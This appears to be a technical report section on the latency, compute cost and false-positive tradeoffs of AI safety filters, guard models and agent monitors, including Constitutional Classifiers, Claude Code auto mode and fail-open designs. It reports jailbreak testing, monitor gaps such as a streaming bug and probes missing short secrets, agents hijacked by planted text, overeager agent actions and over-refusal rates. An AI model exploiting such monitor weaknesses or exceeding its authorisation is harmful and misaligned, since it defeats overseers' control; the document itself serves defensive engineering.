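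These delays were calculated from recorded answers and an average check time, without running a busy service. They describe the delay at the end of the answer. The first words can't appear until the first piece has been generated and checked, which takes about 161 milliseconds at 80 tokens a second. Overlapping the checks doesn't reduce the computing work, because the guard still runs 16 times per answer and later checks cover more text.

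Across five test sets, SentGuard detected an average of 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. Yu and colleagues built one of these sets themselves. On the other four, SentGuard averaged 90.7% detection and 8.1% false alarms, compared with 77.8% and 8.5% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, which checks every token. The test data concentrates on sensitive subjects, so false alarms should be rarer in ordinary traffic.

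Stopping an unsafe answer early also saves computation. The average saving ranged from 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe answer, depending on the test data. If one answer in 100 is unsafe, even the largest saving is only 4.5 tokens per answer, too little to offset the computation the guard uses.

### Checking every token

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, tested a guard that predicts, after each new token, how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be. This should let it intervene before the harmful part appears. To train it, the researchers used four models to generate a total of 16 continuations of each partial answer, then averaged the harmfulness of those continuations.

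The important number for timing is the guard's decision time $r$ divided by the model's time per token $\bar g$:

$$\rho = \frac{r}{\bar g}$$

Kavumba and colleagues estimate that $\lceil\rho\rceil - 1$ extra tokens reach the user while the guard makes a decision, which means none if $\rho$ is at most 1 and one if $\rho$ is 1.5. The estimate assumes that the guard never builds up a backlog. A guard with $\rho = 1.5$ that processed tokens strictly one at a time would be 100 tokens behind after the model had written 300.

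An 8-billion-parameter model took 9.8 milliseconds per token on an Nvidia H100 GPU. These are the results for four versions of the guard.

| Guard | Time per decision (ms) | Stopped in time | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 1 billion parameters | 3.7 | 92.3% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 3.2 | 92.9% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 6.0 | 92.4% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 9.5 | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

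All four guards kept up with the model on average. The largest took almost as much GPU time as the model it was checking. Apart from a lower false-positive rate, it performed little better than the smaller ones. A 70-billion-parameter model took 99.2 milliseconds per token, and even the largest guard needed less than a tenth of that time.

"Stopped in time" means the guard intervened before the end of the sentence in which the harm began. That may be early enough to prevent dangerous instructions, but it's too late for a password in the middle of a sentence. The guard also waits for two unsafe scores in a row before it stops the answer, which reduces false alarms but delays the stop by at least one token. To protect short secrets, an operator would also need to hold back text before showing it to the user.

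Checking every token doesn't necessarily take more computing time than checking sentences. For a 160-token answer, the 1-billion-parameter Llama guard would need about 512 milliseconds in total, while SentGuard's 16 checks need 576 milliseconds. The comparison is rough because the two guards differ in size and the tests used different setups. But it shows that the number of checks is a poor measure of computing time, because a token-level guard can reuse its earlier work and process only one new token per check.

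### Cascades

Most text is harmless, so an operator can check everything cheaply and use an expensive check only for doubtful cases. If the cheap check costs $c_1$, the expensive one costs $c_2$ and a share $p$ of the traffic goes on to the second, the expected cost per request is

$$C = c_1 + p\,c_2$$

If a 2-millisecond check screens every request and passes 5% of them to a 100-millisecond check, the average computing time is $2 + 0.05 \times 100 = 7$ milliseconds per request. That is about a fourteenth of the time needed to run the slower check on every request. If each check's delay equals its computing time, 95% of requests wait 2 milliseconds and the rest wait 102.

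In a cascade, the second check examines only the text that the first one flags, so it can't catch leaks the first one misses. If the first check flags 98% of real leaks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93%. The first check should therefore flag text readily, since a false alarm at that stage only triggers a second check.

An attacker can increase the average filtering time by sending text that looks doubtful. If $p$ rises from 5% to 50%, the average goes from 7 to 52 milliseconds. The second stage needs either spare capacity for this or a limit on how many escalations each account can cause.

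Cascades may also save less time when they look for personal data than when they look for rare kinds of dangerous content, because many ordinary business answers contain names. If the first check sends 40% of answers to the next check for that reason, filtering takes an average of 42 milliseconds per answer.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for filters on its own models. These filters look for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not leaked data, so their detection rates can't be applied to passwords or customer records. Their overhead is still a useful guide to what a model-based filter needs.

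In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, which they called a "constitution". They had a language model generate training examples from the list, expanded these with translations and paraphrases, and trained two classifiers. One reads the user's input. The other reads the output as the model writes it and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the output stops.

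The paper's main results come from two versions of the system. In the first, both classifiers were based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any commercial service.

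The second version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and a revised constitution for chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. This version, with its low refusal rate, had only automated tests, because the long human test was run on the first version, which was impractical to deploy.

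The human test also exposed a fault that, for a time, let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. At 80 tokens a second, that is 1.6 seconds of text. An operator should test whether the stream stops when an answer is flagged, as well as how often the classifier is right.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced an "exchange classifier" that judges the output together with the conversation that led to it. This uses more computation than judging the output alone, so the paper also added a cascade in which a smaller classifier checks everything first.

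The third change was to replace that first classifier with a linear probe. As a model generates text, it computes many internal numbers for each token. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

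In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on a combined score:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{probe} + 0.45\,z_{classifier}$$

In tests on recorded attacks, the combination worked better than either part alone, probably because the parts make different mistakes. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

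The table compares the four designs. A serious failure is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computation (earlier design = 100) | Live traffic refused | Serious failures in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
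| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The cascade fits the cost formula well. Its first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 3$, the expected cost is 1.3, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, matching the paper's figure. Most of the saving over the exchange classifier came from newer models and better engineering, which had already cut the cost by a factor of three before the cascade brought the total reduction to a factor of 5.4.

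The paper's headline claim is a 40-fold reduction relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any design in the table. The reduction relative to the earlier design is about 29-fold. If that design added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the final system adds less than 1%.

The refusal rates also need careful interpretation. Cunningham and colleagues contrast 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but when they measured the earlier design themselves, they got 0.073%, and two of the other designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

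The test results don't prove that the final system is the most robust. A single failure in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 28 per million, a range that includes the earlier design's rate of about 19 per million. Testers found no universal jailbreak in the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find some in the two-stage cascade, with considerable effort.

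A company that rents its model usually can't use a probe, because the provider doesn't expose the model's internal activations. Probes trained this way may also miss short secrets. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over many tokens to avoid false alarms, so an eight-token access key could pass before the average rises enough to flag it.

### Slowest-case delay

An average delay can hide long waits for some requests. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports delays for a guard model running on one accelerator at 5 to 50 requests a second. The median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds, while the slowest 10% took at least 57 to 61 milliseconds, against a target of keeping that threshold below 100. The guard answers with a single token, allow or block, so it spends nearly all of its time on prefill, the processing of the input. The single-token answer also prevents the attacks described earlier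 that make guard models write long replies. The measurements exclude network delays, and each check covers at most 4,096 tokens of text, so a 10,000-token document would need at least three checks.

Slow checks matter more for agents because each task can require many checks. If an agent makes 20 model calls, each with an input check and an output check, it waits for 40 checks. If delays are independent, the probability that at least one check falls in the slowest 10% is $1 - 0.9^{40}$, or 98.5%. Parallel detectors have the same problem. If ten run at once and each is slow 1% of the time, about 10% of requests wait for a slow one.

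Some guards also write an explanation of their decision. *Protect* (2025) puts the verdict first, so the application can act on it without waiting for the explanation, though generating the explanation still takes computing power. Even with these measures, some checks will not finish in time, and the operator has to decide what happens to those requests.

### When filters and models share hardware

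Under light load, a filter can use accelerator time that the model doesn't need. Under heavy load, every millisecond it uses comes out of the service's capacity. If the model needs $m$ seconds of accelerator time per request and the filter needs $f$, the maximum number of requests a second falls from $1/m$ to

$$\frac{1}{m+f}$$

The example server from earlier can handle 20 ordinary requests a second. A filter on the same hardware that added 23.7% to the work would reduce this to 16.2. At 15 requests a second, the server would be busy 93% of the time instead of 75%, and in the simple queueing model used earlier, the average time per request would more than quadruple. A filter that added 1% to the work would increase that time by about 4%. At 17 requests a second, the server with the first filter could not keep up.

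*PGuard* (2026) notes that even a small guard built into the main model can slow it down, because the guard starts extra GPU operations and can make the model wait for results. The paper's design tracks every token but calculates a risk score only at selected positions, and it transfers the scores without stopping the model. An operator who used this design and withheld text until it was checked would need to hold back at least as many tokens as lie between two scores.

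Moving filters to the server's CPU can also slow the model, because the CPU prepares work for the GPU. *Measurement-Driven Diagnosis and Mitigation of Host-CPU Co-location Interference in Single-GPU LLM Serving* (2026) ran three programs, including a web server, alongside a language model. Without isolation, the model's throughput fell by roughly 58% to 79%. The most effective isolation method cut the loss to 4% to 9%, but time to first token still rose by at least 61%. None of the programs was a text filter, and a light pattern search would probably interfere much less.

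Running the filters on separate accelerators prevents this competition, but the operator has to provide enough of them. At 15 requests a second, with one input check and one output check each, the filters run 30 checks a second, which is within the range that *Persona Guardrail* tested on one accelerator. If each request instead started an agent that made ten model calls, the filters would run 300 checks a second and need about six accelerators.

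## Wrongly blocked requests, lost usefulness and failed checks

Most of a filter's mistakes are on harmless text, because most text is harmless. Suppose a service sends a million answers, of which 100 contain a leak. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 95 leaks and misses five. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless answers, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are correct.

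### Why rare leaks produce mostly false alarms

If a share $\pi$ of answers contain a leak, and the detector has recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, precision depends far more on $F$ than on $R$. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless answers.

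Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that search an agent's record of tool calls for signs that attackers have hijacked it with planted text. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One detector ranked a random hijacked session above a random harmless one 87.9% of the time, but they calculated that only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions.

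Precision also depended on how closely the harmless sessions resembled attacks. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. At the 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they all resembled attacks.

An operator can raise precision without a better detector by checking only where leaks are likely. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this approach for systems that detect impersonation. Suppose 50,000 of the million answers draw on confidential files, and these contain 90 of the 100 leaks. A detector that runs only on them catches about 86 leaks and raises 499 false alarms, so about 15% of its alarms are correct. However, the service misses nine or ten more leaks than it would if it checked every answer.

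### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the score at which to block. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer with a given score contains a leak, $C_{miss}$ the cost of releasing a leak and $C_{block}$ the cost of blocking a harmless answer. Releasing the answer costs $p\,C_{miss}$ on average, and blocking it costs $(1-p)\,C_{block}$. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

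$$p > \frac{C_{block}}{C_{block} + C_{miss}}$$

The table applies this to the detector above, using invented costs for a bank's internal assistant and a public chatbot that each send a million answers.

| | Bank | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a missed leak | $20,000 | $100 |
| Cost of a wrongful block | $10 | $2 |
| Block if the probability of a leak exceeds | 0.05% | 2% |
| Harm prevented by blocking every alarm | $1,900,000 | $9,500 |
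| Cost of the 9,999 wrongful blocks | $99,990 | $19,998 |

When an alarm goes off, the probability of a leak is 0.94%. The bank should still block the answer, even though about 99 in 100 of those blocks will be wrong. The chatbot should let the answer through or pass it to a more accurate check. A leak from the chatbot would do less harm, partly because much of the personal data it handles is what users have typed about themselves.

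Wrongly blocking a request denies the user an answer and can also make them want to use the model less. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who says his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because its safeguards kept intervening.

At the other extreme, Anthropic released its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, which corresponds to a very large $C_{miss}$ in the same rule. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a deliberate safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless but are still blocked.

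The probability $p$ also depends on who is asking. OpenAI refuses fewer cybersecurity requests from vetted professionals because they are less likely to be attackers. A company could likewise set a higher threshold for payroll staff, who routinely handle salary data, than for everyone else.

The rule works only if $p$ is accurate, and a detector's score of 0.9 rarely means a 90% chance of a leak. To estimate $p$, the operator has to count how many past answers with similar scores were leaks. People may also disagree about what counts as a leak. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), three reviewer personas judged 125 hostile or ambiguous agent actions. The most pragmatic labelled 87 safe, and the most cautious labelled 45. On these actions, the policy with the lowest expected loss was to send almost everything to a person, because the guard could catch every danger only with a false-alarm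 rate of about 100%.

### Harmless requests refused

Refusal rates depend heavily on which harmless requests researchers test. *PGuard* wrongly blocked an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of queries in real text traffic, depending on the version. On two benchmarks designed to provoke wrongful refusals, the averages ranged from 6.1% to 15.4%. At a 4% rate, someone who sends 25 queries a day would still be wrongly blocked about once a day.

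Several filters that each wrongly block a tolerable number of requests can together block too many. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested 100 harmless prompts matched to harmful ones and counted every prompt that got no answer, whether a filter blocked it or the model refused it. The model alone failed to answer 8%. The rate was 26% with a guard model and 56% with six other safeguards combined. An instruction that primed the model to refuse raised the rate to 39% without blocking anything itself. These prompts were harder than ordinary traffic.

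Before loosening a filter, an operator needs to know whether the filter or the model is refusing requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the two separately for Claude Opus 5 on a set of difficult but harmless prompts. The provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts and the model refused another 6.2%, so the classifier caused nearly three-quarters of the refusals.

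*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes an easy way to separate a guard's refusals from the model's own. The guard returns one fixed refusal text, and the operator counts the responses that match it exactly. The guard's share of all refusals ranged from 0% to 99% across the paper's tests, so a low leak rate is weak evidence of whether the guard or the model prevented the leaks.

### Needed details removed from an answer

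Redaction can make an answer worse without blocking it. Yashwant and colleagues treat a leak as a privacy failure and over-redaction as a quality failure, because the model cannot use information that has been removed. Their CV test counted the business terms that remained after redaction, but keeping those terms does not guarantee a good answer.

In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a small model answered each prompt twice, once with personal data or secrets intact and once with placeholders instead, and a judge model chose the better reply. The judge preferred the reply to the unredacted prompt in 75% to 80% of cases. The samples had only 20 to 50 prompts, and the judge's choices don't measure how much worse the other replies were. The loss could be a slightly less personal greeting or a missing figure that the user needed.

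*Judging Before Propagation* (2026) measured both leak protection and usefulness in teams of agents where some members were compromised. Its method judges each piece of information before one agent passes it to another, based on what the recipient needs for its part of the task. According to the paper, this limits how many different protected items reach the compromised agents. The milder of the method's two modes kept between 84.4% and 98.8% of the team's usefulness, depending on which models acted as agents and judge. The stricter mode held back more information but risked removing more of what the task needed.

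A system can score well on leakage rate alone by being unhelpful. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the PrivacyLens benchmark, which scores helpfulness from 0 to 3 and also includes an adjusted leakage rate, calculated only from replies that score 2 or 3. Here are two invented assistants that each handle 100 requests and leak only in helpful replies.

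| | Helpful replies | Leaks | Leakage rate | Adjusted leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious assistant | 20 | 10 | 10% | 50% |
| Helpful assistant | 80 | 16 | 16% | 20% |

The cautious assistant leaks less overall, but half of its useful replies contain a leak.

Unhelpful replies can leak data too. *Capable but Careless* (2026) sorted computer-using agents' runs by whether they finished the task and whether they leaked data. Kimi-K2.6 failed to finish but leaked nothing in 34.2% of scenarios, and it both failed to finish and leaked in another 22.2%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 50.4% and 5.1%. The adjusted rate would miss leaks from unfinished tasks, so an operator should look at all four combinations of finishing and leaking.

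### Tasks that fail because one step was blocked

If a check wrongly blocks a share $f$ of harmless steps, errors are independent and one block ends the task, a task with $k$ steps gets through with probability

$$(1-f)^k$$

At a 1% false-positive rate, that is 61% for 50 steps.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards on agents that carry out physical household-style instructions. The last column below shows the completion rate without a guard multiplied by the share of harmless tasks each guard let through.

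| Guard | False-positive rate | Tasks completed | Predicted completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.9% | – |
| Llama Guard, checking at the perception stage | 2.7% | 59.2% | 60.2% |
| EMBGuard, checking the plan and the camera image | 18.1% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| EMBGuard, checking the plan only | 26.8% | 45.2% | 45.3% |

The prediction is almost exact, so a wrongful block probably ended the task, and the guards probably did little other damage. Checks on plans raised more false alarms than checks at the perception stage, plausibly because detailed plans contain verbs that look dangerous out of context.

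Stricter rules for tools can have a larger effect than wrongful blocks alone suggest. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) ran 45 tests at each of five strictness levels.

| Policy | Violations prevented | Tasks completed | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three loosest levels | 0% | 35.6% | 0% |
| Fourth level | 59.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Strictest level | 68.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Completion fell by 22 points at the fourth level, more than three times the false-block rate. Constraints and budgets first took effect at that level, and they may have ended tasks in ways that were not counted as false blocks. The strictest level halved completion again and raised prevention by 8 points, but there were so few runs that this last halving could reflect a difference of about three tasks.

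Some harmless tasks fail because two protections have mismatched rules. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a policy gate approved each action before a sandbox carried it out. The gate allowed changes to a whole workspace and a temporary area, but the sandbox could write only to the current session's folder. As a result, 6 of 54 harmless tasks passed the gate and then failed, while the gate wrongly denied none. The system let through 9 of 117 attempts to get around its rules, while Claude Opus 5 without it let through 53 of 59 in a different sample. Giving the gate and sandbox the same boundaries would remove the confusion, but the six tasks would succeed only if the operator gave the sandbox access to more files.

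A system can also let the agent recover from a block. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. At that rate, a third of sessions with 100 such calls would include at least one wrongful block. The agent receives the reason for the block and may try another approach, so a wrongful block usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the software asks the user or, if nobody is there, ends the run.

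Retrying doesn't help when the agent has no permitted alternative. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newer Fable 5.1 scored zero on every OSWorld 2.0 computer-use task in which its safeguards intervened. The FIDES and CaMeL results showed that agents under information-flow control fail tasks in the same way. An output cap can also cut off an answer before its conclusion.

### Whether stronger protection always costs usefulness

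For a given detector, lowering the threshold catches more leaks but also blocks more harmless text. Claude Code's two-stage classifier illustrates this tradeoff. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, checks each action first. A slower stage then re-examines any action the filter flags, reasoning about it.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Data-theft attempts missed | Overeager actions missed |
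|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 5.7% | 17% |

The data-theft attempts were 1,000 synthetic cases. The 17% is imprecise because it comes from only 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. If the rates in the first two columns held for a million actions with 100 theft attempts, the second stage would prevent about 81,000 wrongful blocks and let through 3.9 more thefts. By the cost rule, the second stage is worth having unless a theft does more than about 21,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

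A better detector can reduce both kinds of error. *StepShield* (2026) compared guards that watch for agents misbehaving. A pattern-based guard caught 86% of the misbehaviour and wrongly flagged 78% of harmless cases, while a language-model judge caught 95.4% and wrongly flagged 5.6%. With misbehaviour in 8.1% of cases, precision was about 9% for the pattern-based guard and 60% for the judge. But at the rate of one leak in 10,000 answers, the judge's precision would be only 0.17%.

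Other results support the same conclusion but are less conclusive. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a higher F1 score than all competing methods on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes safe questions with alarming words, and a false-positive rate of 4%. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports higher safety than competing methods and almost no wrongful refusals on seven standard benchmarks, but most of those benchmarks contain mathematics, coding and factual questions, which are unlikely to trigger a filter. *MirrorGuard* (2026) claims few wrongful refusals and the same security as a strict monitor that refused 22.2% of harmless computer tasks. In all three papers, the researchers tested their own method.

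A drop in wrongful blocks doesn't prove that a detector has improved. Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier, retrained it and cut biology interventions by about 85%. The company says the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests, but gives no miss rate. Cybersecurity interventions fell by about 60% with Fable 5.1, partly because Anthropic changed its policy and now lets the model search for software vulnerabilities, which it used to block. In the test with household-style tasks, adding the camera image to EMBGuard's check reduced false positives but let more attacks through.

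The clearest gains come from giving the check better information, such as who will receive the text. For example, Anthropic lets organisations list the storage locations and websites they trust so that auto mode stops blocking routine internal work, but this helps only while the list is accurate.

### When a check does not finish

If a check crashes, times out or returns something the software can't read, the system either lets the request through (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed). Requests can overload a guard model as well as the main model, and the operator then has to make this choice for every user who shares the guard.

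Suppose 1% of the million checks in the earlier example don't finish. If the failures are random, the 10,000 unchecked answers contain one leak. The table also includes a simpler backup check with 60% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate. It uses the same invented costs as before.

| Response to the failure | Leaks released | Harmless answers blocked | Cost to bank | Cost to chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
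| Fail open | 1 | 0 | $20,000 | $100 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 9,999 | $99,990 | $19,998 |
| Use the simpler check | 0.4 | 50 | $8,500 | $140 |

When checks fail at random, failing open costs less than failing closed, even for the bank, because so few of the unchecked answers contain leaks. But an attacker who can make checks fail will choose which answers go unchecked. If one unchecked answer in 1,000 contained a leak, failing open would cost the bank $200,000. A system that fails open should therefore watch for failures that cluster around particular users or documents.

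For text, the simpler check is usually the best fallback, since pattern and record matching take little time. If the text is already streaming, the application can pause it while the backup check runs. The application should fail closed, blocking the answer, where a single leak would do serious harm, for example when the answer draws on medical records.

Retrieval can fail closed one document at a time. If the permission service doesn't respond, the application leaves out the documents it can't verify and answers from the rest. It should also tell the user that some sources were unavailable. Otherwise, the user may mistake a summary of three contracts for a summary of all five.

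Irreversible actions should fail closed, because nobody can recall an email or a payment after a late verdict. The application can queue the action and keep a reduced set of tools running, so the agent can still read files and draft the message. Fixed rules add protection that doesn't depend on the classifier finishing. For example, Claude Code applies its users' deny rules before the classifier sees an action.

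Failing closed can increase false positives. AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested, flags an action whenever the verdict is unreadable. When they ran it on Claude Sonnet 5.5, the model refused to give a verdict 174 times. Counting those refusals as flags raised the false-positive rate from 2.8% to 3.8%.

Some providers use a weaker model as the fallback. Fable 5 and 5.1 pass most blocked requests to an Opus model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that users see a notice of the switch and a label showing which model replied. Users can turn off switching, and a block then pauses the conversation instead. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar switch to GPT-5.2 for requests that look like misuse. When its extra checks take time, OpenAI also tells some users that they can retry with a faster, less capable model. A weaker model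 is a suitable fallback for requests involving dangerous knowledge, because it may lack that knowledge. A leaked password is just as harmful when a weaker model leaks it, so for private data the fallback has to restrict what the model reads or sends.

Human review is a less safe fallback than it sounds, because people approve most of what they see. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the software replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

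Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. A separate stress test, summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, found that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the rest. That test examined 253 actions from purpose-built scenarios, many of a kind that auto mode never sends to its classifier. Even among actions of the kind it does check, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked. Other operators can't expect the same rates from either test. But the decline over a session suggests that human review works best when few requests reach each reviewer.

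### Measuring the balance in operation

An operator can begin with a trial in which the detector records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. This gives the false-positive rate on the service's own traffic before any user is wrongly blocked. During the trial, sensitive data can still leak, and the records contain the most sensitive text in the system. The trial also can't show whether people rephrase a blocked request or give up. To learn that, the operator has to turn on blocking for a small random group and compare how many tasks users finish with and without it.

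Reviewers can estimate precision by checking a sample of the alarms, but finding missed leaks by sampling the released answers is much harder. In the opening example, the detector passes 989,906 answers, five of which contain a leak. A random sample of 10,000 would most likely contain none of the five, and finding none would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 300 released answers per million contain a leak. Reviewers do better to concentrate on answers that scored just below the threshold.

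An operator can measure a detector's recall directly by planting records. If the operator puts 200 fake customer records in a test account, asks the assistant to reveal them, and the detector catches 190, recall is about 95%, give or take 3 points. The estimate applies only to records like the planted ones.

Appeals find mistakes that a sample misses, if users know about the block. Fable 5 originally had hidden safeguards for some AI-development tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised and decided to make them visible, while warning that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Even a visible block can be hard to understand, because Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user didn't write can trigger one. The number of appeals is a poor measure of the error rate, because many blocked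 users leave without appealing and unnoticed leaks rarely lead to appeals.

These measurements go out of date. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools that a detector had learned, its false-positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7% at the same threshold. A company that gives its agents new tools could see a similar change. Updating the main model can also disturb a filter that reads its internal activations. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tests for this by running the same harmless examples before and after an update, and counts the filter as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. A filter with a lower false-positive rate may also be catching less of what it should block.

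A low average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 95% of a service's harmless answers are in English, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and the other 5% are in other languages, with a rate of 10.5%. The overall rate is 1%, yet harmless answers in the other languages are wrongly blocked 21 times as often as those in English. A department whose ordinary work is full of names and account numbers can also have a rate well above the average. The operator therefore needs separate figures for each language and user group, with enough examples in each, because at a rate of 1%, a sample of 1,000 harmless answers should contain only about ten false alarms.

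A higher threshold for the affected group would reduce its wrongful blocks but let more of that group's data leak. In languages where the detector already misses more, as it did in Hindi and Telugu in Hsu and Berlin's tests, the operator needs one trained on better examples of those languages.
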